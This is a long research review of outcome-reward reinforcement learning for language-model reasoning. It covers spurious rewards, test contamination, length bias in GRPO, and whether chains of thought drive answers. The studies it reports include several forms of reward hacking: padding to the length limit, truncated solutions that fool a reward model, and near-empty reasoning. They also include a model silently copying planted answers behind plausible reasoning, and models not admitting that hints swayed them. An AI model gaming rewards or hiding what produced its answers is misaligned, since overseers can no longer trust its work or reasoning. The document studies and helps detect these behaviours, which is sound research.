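*Spurious Rewards* shows that a model's score can rise a long way during reinforcement learning without the model learning any new reasoning. It isn't an example of an outcome-only reward selecting a bad method, because a random reward doesn't depend on the response and so can't favour a shortcut over a sound derivation. In the earlier two-path example, a coin toss would reward both paths equally often, so the gradient would be zero.

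Changing the prompt can produce some of the gain without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat template, standard text wrapped around each question, substantially lowered the untrained model's accuracy. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from training only returned the model to the score it could already get without the template.

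The same caution applies to gains from true rewards, but the extra 7.7 points over random rewards (29.1 − 21.4) don't necessarily measure how much the model learned, because the two rewards may have raised the score in different ways. With true rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Random rewards didn't produce this pattern. Bringing out an existing skill can also be worthwhile, and the reasoning may be sound. *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or incorrect rewards as a control to show how much of an improvement depends on the reward being correct.

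### Testing for contamination

Wu, Zhang and colleagues have a different explanation for why Qwen models benefit. They argue that many of the test problems were already in the models' training data, which is called contamination, and that further training made the models more likely to produce the memorised answers.

Researchers tested for recall by giving models only the first part of each problem. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and then correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

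The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but to only 2% of those from LiveMathBench, which is newer. These results are very hard to explain without contamination. However, they don't show that the model answers from memory when it sees the whole problem, because it may still work out a problem it has memorised.

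Wu, Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training on problems that no model could have seen. They used a program to generate arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, some needing five steps and some ten. They trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on 300 others.

The answers had long decimal parts, so a model would almost never match one exactly. The true reward therefore gave partial credit according to how close the model's answer a was to the correct answer b:

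reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

A tiny constant added to |b| prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 100.4, it loses 0.2 for the absolute error and 0.002 for the relative error, leaving a reward of 0.798.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and any gains were marginal. Reversing the reward, so that wrong answers earned more, made performance collapse.

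This shows that random rewards don't improve the model at every kind of mathematics, and that true rewards can help even when there is nothing to recall. Wu, Zhang and colleagues go further and say that it rules out general mathematical strength as the reason for Qwen's gains on MATH-500. But besides being new, these problems involve long calculations with awkward decimals, while most MATH problems require choosing a method. A habit such as code reasoning could help with MATH problems the model has never seen but not with these, since the model can't run the code. A closer comparison would use new problems in the style of MATH.

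### Looking for recall inside the network

A model may have memorised answers before training but not given them. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that training with spurious rewards switches on a previously unused route to those memories. To try to locate this route, they compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards.

They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model can predict a text more easily. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. As Qwen was trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the right answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity on the answers stayed high. This fits the idea that training made stored answers easier to retrieve while slightly damaging Qwen's general language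 ability.

Next they copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They interpret layers 18 to 20 as triggering recall and later layers as adapting to the result.

To test this, they restored the weights in part of layers 18 to 20 to their values from before training. They then measured the effect on problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which they call "leaked" problems.

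| Accuracy on "leaked" problems (%) | Untrained model | Trained model | Trained model with layers 18–20 reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78 | 98 | 86 |
| MinervaMath | 50 | 88 | 72 |

Resetting those layers removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, so the layers contribute to the improvement on these older problem sets. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% throughout.

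It is less clear that they contribute recall. A problem can go from wrong to right because the model has started using code or stopped making formatting mistakes, or simply by chance. This worry is more serious because the untrained model solved 78% of the MATH-500 problems in this test, even though Yan and colleagues had picked them because it had got them wrong. Many of the "leaked" answers were evidently within its reach already. Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as contaminated because scores on it changed so much, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues' completion test found almost no sign that Qwen had seen those problems.

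Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower accuracy on contaminated problems by about 4 points by strengthening or weakening ten neurons in layer 18. Accuracy on clean problems showed no consistent pattern. But the researchers chose the neurons partly by how strongly each one promotes the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them might help even if the model had never memorised anything.

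Their last experiment is the most useful for estimating how much of the gain depends on recall. They trained a simple classifier to detect signs of recall in layer 19, and weakened 50 neurons in that layer only when the classifier found those signs. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems whose answers had gone from wrong to right, and weakening the neurons made the model fail 19 of those 79. It flagged none of the 30 problems from AIME 2025 or the 100 from LiveMathBench.

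By this test, about 15% of the newly right answers depended on the suspected route. The true share could be higher, since weakening some neurons may not block recall completely. It could also be lower, because the classifier was trained on the same "leaked" group and may respond to code or some other feature of those solutions.

Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, but not in Llama or OLMo. They also found that Qwen3-8B can complete truncated test problems. This makes recall a more plausible explanation for the miracle steps, which came from a smaller Qwen3 model on problem sets that included MATH-500 and AIME 2024. But the network analysis covers only training with spurious rewards, so it doesn't show whether true rewards strengthen the same route.

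### Where the clipping and contamination accounts agree and compete

The two accounts are partly compatible, because clipping could be how training amplifies the contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues use the clipping argument themselves, saying that Qwen assigns high probabilities to the right answers on MATH-500 because it has seen them, and that clipping pushes those probabilities higher still. On the ten-step calculations, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, so the probabilities drift little. Both teams agree that random rewards bring out something that was already in the model.

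Shao, Li and colleagues emphasise reasoning in code when explaining the effects of random-reward training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues emphasise stored answers and reject the code explanation, partly because the model's responses to MATH-500 changed relatively little during training. The overlap between old and new responses was 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for ten-step calculations. But this is weak evidence against code reasoning, since most responses to MATH-500 already used code before training.

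Writing Python and recalling answers may also be hard to separate. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen truncated problems, some of its answers included working Python code, which suggests that it had seen those problems alongside programs that solve them. For such problems, starting a response with Python could itself help the model recall the answer.

One way to tell recall from derivation is to change the numbers in a problem, because a memorised answer will then be wrong but a useful method will still work. Shao, Li and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in common test problems change, so it can't be relying only on stored answers. But it stops writing code when the same problems are given a different story, which suggests that it recognises familiar types of problem. Neither result shows what random rewards add.

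Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. In their random-reward runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and the model often improved with clipping switched off and sometimes got worse with it on. These results conflict with those in *Spurious Rewards*, although both teams saw large differences between runs. Chen, Li and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from random rewards and attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

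They also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This doesn't by itself show that clipping is unimportant, because with random rewards the ordinary signal averages out to zero, while a bias from clipping would keep pushing in the same direction. The typical total of random pushes of size 17 grows only with the square root of their number, so steady pushes of size 1 would match it after 17², or 289, steps.

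Their main evidence against contamination is a gain in a model outside the Qwen-Math family. Random rewards without clipping raised the MATH-500 score of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell. The model also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may well be contaminated, didn't gain as much. Yet Chen, Li and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so the distilled model's gain doesn't rule out contamination.

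They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards harm them less. If n of 16 responses are right, the expected loss of useful advantage is n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 when half are right and only 1.75 when 14 are. But a perfect reward would have provided the same total useful advantage, so on average random rewards destroy all of the useful signal, however strong the model is. The formula may help explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but it doesn't explain why they rise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, still considers the cause an open question, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

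## Can the length of an answer become a shortcut?

The length of an answer could in principle act as a shortcut, but most of the evidence cited for this is about something else. Chen and colleagues, who tested models on altered rules, mention answer length as an example of a subtler shortcut but don't test it.

People often confuse four claims: that right answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, that GRPO weights long and short responses differently, that models exploit rewards for length, and that learned reward models give higher scores to certain lengths. Only the first concerns a reward that simply checks the answer. The second concerns the training algorithm, and the last two concern other kinds of reward.

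Length also differs from digit-cancelling because being short doesn't produce an answer, and a short wrong response still gets no reward. Length could do harm indirectly if short attempts succeeded more often in training and the model then wrote too little on problems that need more working.

### Right answers are usually shorter

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured the response lengths of three Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table gives the averages in tokens.

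| Model size | MATH, right | MATH, wrong | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3,792 | 10,485 | 6,987 | 13,401 |
| 7B | 3,295 | 14,442 | 7,634 | 19,420 |
| 32B | 3,619 | 10,720 | 8,059 | 14,696 |

Wrong responses were roughly two to four times as long as right ones. Much of this could be because harder problems draw both longer responses and more errors. Suppose a model gets equal numbers of easy and hard problems. It always writes 1,000 tokens on an easy problem and is right 90% of the time, and always writes 5,000 on a hard one and is right 10% of the time. Its right responses will average 1,400 tokens and its wrong ones 4,600, even though length has no connection with correctness on either kind of problem. The table shows signs of this effect, because right answers on AIME are about twice as long as right answers on the easier MATH problems.

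GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so differences between problems don't affect the advantages. But correct responses to a single problem can also be shorter than incorrect ones. A model that gets stuck may keep writing until it reaches the length limit, and a response with no final answer counts as wrong.

Chen, Min and colleagues worry that a model trained on answers may learn from this pattern that shorter responses score higher, but it won't necessarily do so. Suppose half of a model's attempts go smoothly and reach the right answer in 1,000 tokens. In the other half, the model hits an obstacle and is equally likely to guess at once or work on to 5,000 tokens. Guessing has a 5% chance of being right, and working on has a 40% chance. Short responses are then right 68% of the time and long ones 40%. But when the model hits an obstacle, it earns more reward on average by working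 on. The worry would come true only if training made the model briefer in both situations.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) report in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* that responses grew longer in one model and shorter in another during training. A 32-billion-parameter base model started with responses of about 500 tokens, and these grew steadily as its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 2.1% to 37.1%. The 1.5B model in the table already wrote long responses, and these became slightly shorter as its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.3%. These changes look more like models adjusting their length to what works than models learning that shorter responses earn more reward. The paper also cites earlier work by Su and colleagues, who found that both very short and very long responses to the same question are less likely to be right.

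To stop the model from learning to be brief, Chen, Min and colleagues tried training only on questions where its right responses were longer on average than its wrong ones. The reward still depended on the answer, but responses grew longer and accuracy suffered. Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly testing length as a cue, but the filter itself selects for length. Even if length and correctness were unrelated, right responses would be longer on some questions by chance, and keeping only those questions would push the model to write more. The result shows that a correlation between length and correctness can change how much a model writes, but not that ordinary answer-only training has this effect.

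### How GRPO weights long and short responses

Responses often get longer during answer-only training, and researchers have taken this as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that some of the increase comes from how GRPO averages its updates.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

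E[A × Σ_t ∇ log π(o_t | question, earlier tokens)]

where A is the response's advantage (here its reward minus the group average), o_t is the token at position t, and π is the policy. Every token receives the full advantage. GRPO instead divides each response's sum by its length.

| Advantage | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

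A wrong response therefore gets a smaller penalty per token if it is long, and a right response gets a larger boost per token if it is short. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours shorter responses when the answer is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

The effect depends on when the model makes the choice that determines length. Suppose it has already made an error from which it won't recover, and is equally likely to stop at 100 tokens or carry on to 1,000. Both endings have an advantage of −1, so the push on the log-odds of stopping is

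0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.01 + 0.001) = −0.00225

Training makes the model more likely to continue writing, although this doesn't increase its reward. Without the division by length, the penalties for stopping and continuing would be equal, and training would favor neither. But if the model makes this choice before the outcome is settled, and short and long responses succeed equally often, the effects of right and wrong responses cancel.

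*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that right and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias does not have a very significant effect on training. It reports a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that applies clipping to whole responses.

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response's length and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with each version, using an answer-only reward. Responses grew under both at first. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong responses on the test problems much shorter, with little change in accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect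 came from removing the length division.

The problem also occurs in code for PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO builds on. PPO's formula does not divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pre-training code, where it is harmless because every text has the same length.

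Independent evidence also suggests that wrong responses contribute to the growth in output length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a fine-tuning method that used both right and wrong responses led to longer outputs than a version that used only right ones.

### Disagreement over the correction

Removing the division by length gives longer responses more influence over each update. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object that this lets wrong responses dominate when they are longer. Suppose a group has two right responses of 100 tokens each and two wrong ones of 1,000 each, with advantages of +1 and −1 respectively. If every token counts equally, the right responses have a total weight of 200 and the wrong ones 2,000. Under GRPO's rule, which divides by length, each pair has a total weight of 2. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) raises the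 same objection.

This imbalance doesn't refute the derivation by Liu, Chen and colleagues, because their update still follows the gradient of the expected reward on average. But any one group is a small sample. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as a tradeoff, with less bias but noisier gradients.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues propose a compromise that averages over tokens separately for right and wrong responses, then weights each average by the number of responses in that group. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six collections of mathematics and coding problems.

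| Model and training set | Average within each response (%) | Average over all tokens (%) | Compromise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

At each run's last point, GRPO's original rule, which averages within each response, did better than averaging over all tokens in three of the four cases. At each run's best point, the order was reversed in three of the four. The choice of rule seems to matter, but neither is consistently better, and most of the differences are small. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also repeated one of its experiments with the correction from Liu, Chen and colleagues and found the same trends in performance.

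This bias does not let a model earn reward by writing longer responses. A long wrong response still has a negative advantage, and the bias changes only how strongly the algorithm penalizes it. Like the clipping bias, it is a property of the update. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that their analysis applies equally to rewards for reasoning steps.

### Paying the model to write more

When the reward itself includes length, models do exploit it. Chen, Min and colleagues wanted to encourage longer reasoning, so they tried the reward

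R = L/L_max + C

where L is the response's length, L_max is the maximum length, and C is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A right answer always scores above 1 and a wrong one never scores above 0, so correctness appears to come first.

The formula can still reward the model more for not finishing. Suppose the model can answer a problem in a tenth of the maximum length, with probability q of being right. Its expected reward is then 2q − 0.9. If it writes to the maximum length without finishing, and the unfinished response counts as wrong, its reward is 1 − 1 = 0. Never answering therefore has a higher expected reward whenever q is below 0.45.

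In the experiment, this reward lengthened responses more than any other method the researchers tried. Accuracy fell, and in the samples they read, fewer responses reached an answer before hitting the limit. They call this reward hacking and conclude that length should come from the model's own exploration. Another reward, which counted up to 20 uses of words such as "wait" and "verify", did not have the same effect on accuracy.

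GRPO can magnify even a small length bonus because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, plus a bonus equal to the fraction of the maximum length it uses. If four responses are all right, three using a tenth of the maximum length and one using a fifth, their rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. The longest then gets an advantage of about +1.73, the same as a lone right answer among four would get under an answer-only reward. It would get the same advantage if all four were wrong. *EFRame* (2025) warns of this problem with any secondary reward, including one for brevity, and uses a simple right-or-wrong reward where possible.

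Penalising long responses can improve accuracy, up to a point. Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths, and in many of their comparisons accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the best penalised version scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

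For the versions that wrote longer responses, the most common answer to each problem tended to be right more often, but more of the individual responses gave a different answer. A length penalty can therefore raise the average score by making responses more consistent, without improving the most common answer.

### Reward models that prefer certain lengths

Some developers train a neural network to score responses instead of checking answers with a program. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, study how length can influence these scores. Such a reward model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. If r_w and r_l are its scores for the preferred and rejected responses, the standard method fits

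P(preferred response wins) = e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l))

Their causal diagram divides the information in a response into causal factors, which should determine the score, and non-causal ones, such as length and style. In a standard reward model both affect the score, so a policy may be able to raise its score by changing the length of a response without changing the quality of the solution.

CausalRM splits the network's internal representation in two and computes the score from the "causal" part alone. A second scorer is trained to predict the preference from the other part, while the representation is adjusted to make that scorer fail. Another component is trained to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which helps keep the network from discarding information.

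This design doesn't guarantee that length ends up in the non-causal part. If preferred solutions in the training pairs tend to be shorter, length helps to predict the preference, and the second scorer is meant to remove anything predictive from the non-causal part. Length could then move into the part that sets the score, so whether CausalRM ignores length has to be tested experimentally.

To test this, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematical solutions by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation of those averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.14 for a version of CausalRM without the split, and 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed to remove length bias. The ordinary reward models tended to score longer solutions lower.

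Problem difficulty could be a confound here too. The training formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same problem, so adding 5 to both would change nothing. A reward model could therefore give lower scores to all solutions of hard problems, which tend to be longer, without favoring shorter solutions within any one problem. Scoring the same solution before and after padding it with harmless text would be a cleaner test of whether length itself affects the score.

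They also used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured how often its final answers were right.

| Reward model used in training | GSM8K and MATH (%) | Five other collections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

CausalRM did best, but it beat GoalRM, another method meant to make reward models more reliable, by only 1.5 and 1.1 points. The standard reward model improved GSM8K accuracy but lowered MATH accuracy from 53.3% to 50.1%.

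InfoRM, which limits how much information the scorer keeps about a response, produced a clear case of reward hacking, in which its scores diverged sharply from the policy's real accuracy as training went on. Yang and colleagues found that the policy had begun to write truncated or incomplete solutions, often without the required box around the final answer. A program that checked for a boxed answer would have given no reward to the responses that lacked one.

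## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A sound chain of thought may have played no part in producing the model's answer. In a 2026 ICML paper, Yu and colleagues tested how training that rewards only the answer changes the role of the reasoning. They measured causal importance, which is whether the model's answer depends on its chain of thought, and sufficiency, which is whether an outside reader could get the answer from the chain of thought alone.

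### Causal importance

To measure causal importance, Yu and colleagues cut the chain of thought off after each token and make the model answer immediately. Suppose the full chain has T tokens and leads to a certain answer. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives that answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after all of them. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

CIR = (1/T) × Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

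where k runs from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, that answer or any other. The divergence is 0 if p_k equals p_T. With base-2 logarithms, it reaches its maximum of 1 if one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

For example, suppose that two models simplify 16/64, and that both end up giving 1/4 a probability of 0.9.

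| Model | Probability of 1/4 during the first four-fifths of the chain | Probability during the last fifth | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs its working | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Settles early | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

A low score can have other causes. A model that reached the answer 1/4 halfway through its reasoning and spent the other half checking it would score about 0.27, even though its answer depended just as much on the derivation. A model that gave its answer a probability of 0.1 from start to finish would score 0, even though it never settled on an answer.

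A high score doesn't mean that the reasoning is sound, either. If a model has to write out the cancelling of the 6s before it can answer 1/4, that invalid step has high causal importance.

### Sufficiency

To measure sufficiency, Yu and colleagues first delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the chain of thought t, which leaves an edited version t′. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then has to follow the reasoning exactly and report the answer it leads to. It does this once with the question q and once without it. If ŷ(q, t′) and ŷ(t′) are the two answers, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR) is

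SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

For 16/64, "divide 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1 and 4" should score 1, because the reader can work out 1/4 without seeing the question. "Divide the top and bottom by their greatest common factor" should score 0, because the reader needs the question to know which fraction to simplify. (By the formula, a reader that found no answer either time would also produce a 1. Empty chains of thought score close to 0 in the results, so the researchers presumably count this as a failure.)

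A chain of thought that says "Cancel the 6s in 16 and 64, leaving 1 over 4" should also score 1, since the reader is told to follow the steps without deviating. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a chain of thought can pass even if it leaves out necessary steps. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one.

### Training on 40 tasks

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzle generators with programs that check the answers. A few are mathematical, such as solving simple equations, but most are tasks like rotating matrices, sorting words or filling in small sudokus. The model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and the reward depended only on the answer.

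Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. The results show that accuracy can improve without the reasoning becoming more useful. Since neither measure fell on more than half the tasks, they don't establish that answer-only training generally makes reasoning worse.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Tasks with high starting scores also tended to have high final scores, particularly for sufficiency, where the correlation was 0.62.

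Some of the final chains of thought were nearly empty. On futoshiki, a puzzle about placing numbers in a grid, the trained Qwen model wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the correct numbers. A Llama model trained on the same task ended up writing "reasoning process here", the prompt's placeholder for the reasoning. The reward didn't penalise either model for this.

The pattern varied with model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. For the 7-billion version, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance stayed close to zero on some tasks. Yu and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes GRPO's length weighting, on five tasks and found similar reasoning.

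They then trained new copies of the model to answer immediately, to test whether it needed to write out its reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies did about 5 points better on average than the model that wrote out its reasoning. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, they did 18 points worse. This is good evidence that the measures identify tasks the model can learn without written reasoning.

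### Results on competition mathematics

The results were much better on mathematics. Yu and colleagues repeated the training on Level 5 of MATH, which contains that collection's hardest problems.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Causal importance | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Sufficiency | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Answer-only training made the model depend more on its reasoning and made that reasoning easier to follow. Accuracy rose by 45 points, so these changes don't strictly require a gain of more than 50. Yu and colleagues suggest that reasoning improves when a task is hard enough to require it. If a model can't solve a problem without intermediate steps, rewarding the answer also tends to reward useful steps.

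But useful steps can still be wrong, as the researchers' example of clearer reasoning shows. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). That triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area also happens to be 4.5.

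This false positive would probably score well on both measures. The model appears to have calculated its answer from the triangle, and a reader who followed its steps would also get 4.5. We therefore can't tell from the higher scores on MATH whether the model's solutions became sounder.

### Fine-tuning on expert solutions first

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies for low scores. One was to show the model good reasoning before the answer-only training. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions. They fine-tuned the model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then trained it with RLVR as before.

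| Expert solutions | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Even two expert solutions clearly improved accuracy, which levelled off at about 0.3 without any and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. Written reasoning could evidently help on these tasks, even though the original model had gained nothing from it.

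The reward after fine-tuning still depended only on the answer, and both measures generally kept rising. So an outcome-only reward doesn't always make reasoning less relevant to the answer. It can reinforce useful reasoning once the model produces some, which fits the earlier point that training can only strengthen responses the policy writes. But the expert solutions may also have taught the model better methods, so the gain in accuracy may not come only from a closer link between reasoning and answer.

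### Adding the measures to the reward

The other remedy needs no expert solutions. Yu and colleagues added one of the measures to the reward:

reward = answer score + α × SR

or

reward = answer score + β × CIR

Setting α and β to 1 gave the best results. Training on either measure generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer-only reward.

A model could raise its sufficiency score just by repeating the question in its reasoning. To check for this, the researchers also calculated a stricter score, for which they removed any paraphrase of the question before the reader saw the text. The stricter score also improved, so repetition doesn't explain the whole gain.

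A model can inflate causal importance in a different way, by reaching the answer later. In the 16/64 example, moving the point where the answer becomes likely from halfway to four-fifths of the way through the reasoning raises the score from 0.27 to 0.42, even if the derivation is the same.

Neither measure checks whether the steps are right. With α = 1, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning gets a total reward of 1, the same as a right answer with insufficient reasoning. Some of the sample responses are more detailed but still badly wrong. One task is to find how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. The model trained on sufficiency labeled 11111000000 an alternating pattern, counted ten swaps for each of two target patterns, and answered −1 because the totals were equal. The model trained on causal importance wrote out two long lists of apparently invented numbers and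 answered 557.

### When the problem gives the answer away

Researchers can show much more easily that a model is taking a shortcut when they plant a clue themselves, because they can remove it and see whether the model's answers change. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) put the correct answer at the start of each training problem, where it looked like a problem number. For example, a problem whose answer was 24 began with "24." They instructed the model to solve the problem itself without cheating, but rewarded it based only on its final answer.

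Qwen2.5-3B learned to copy the number. After training, it failed when the researchers removed the number or replaced it with a wrong one. The researchers also trained a second instance of the model on the same problems without the clue, so the comparison directly shows that an outcome-only reward can teach a shortcut. As in the earlier two-path example, the shortcut always worked in training, while the sound method often failed. Real training sets rarely contain such a perfect clue, but the model also learned to use the clue when only about a quarter of the problems included it.

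The responses could look like ordinary attempts to solve the problem. In one example, a horse moves like a knight on a chessboard. It earns two carrots whenever it lands on a black square, loses one with every move, and can leave when it returns to its starting square. The planted answer was 0. The model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0 because the horse would always lose more than it earned.

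The answer of 0 is correct, but not for the reason the model gives. A knight alternates between white and black squares, so it gains two carrots and loses two in every two moves. The model's explanation contradicts its own calculation and would imply a loss, yet it still ends with the planted number. Wang, Joshi and colleagues don't report how often the responses openly mentioned that number.

The researchers developed a method called TRACE to detect this kind of copying. Like the test for causal importance, it cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer. For mathematics, they sample five answers at each point and calculate the average reward. They plot this average against the share of the reasoning written so far, and the area under the curve is the TRACE score. A model that could earn the reward from the start would score about 1, while one that needed the first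 four-fifths of its reasoning would score about 0.2. TRACE flags a response that scores higher than the model's average before training.

In one test, the researchers tried to identify copied answers among responses to problems with and without the clue. TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. That model relied mostly on finding logical errors, so it could miss a copied answer if the reasoning looked plausible.

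Some shortcuts need written reasoning. In another test, the prompt openly stated the answer, but sometimes as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to use these clues, but its reward still reached nearly 1. It had to write out the calculation, which made the shortcut easier for a reader to catch. Written reasoning like this could have high causal importance even when the model is taking a shortcut.

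Without a planted clue, by contrast, the TRACE score fell during GRPO training, so the model needed increasingly more of its reasoning before it could earn the reward. This agrees with the rise in causal importance on MATH. Both studies found that answer-only training on ordinary mathematics problems made models depend more on their written reasoning.

### How often models mention a hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often fully trained models acknowledge using a hint on multiple-choice questions. Young gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as having influenced a model if the model changed its answer to the option the hint pointed to.

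The average influence rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. One kind of hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, rarely had any effect. The other five kinds added text to the prompt and influenced 10,276 answers, about a third of the hinted runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged (%) |
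|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5 |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
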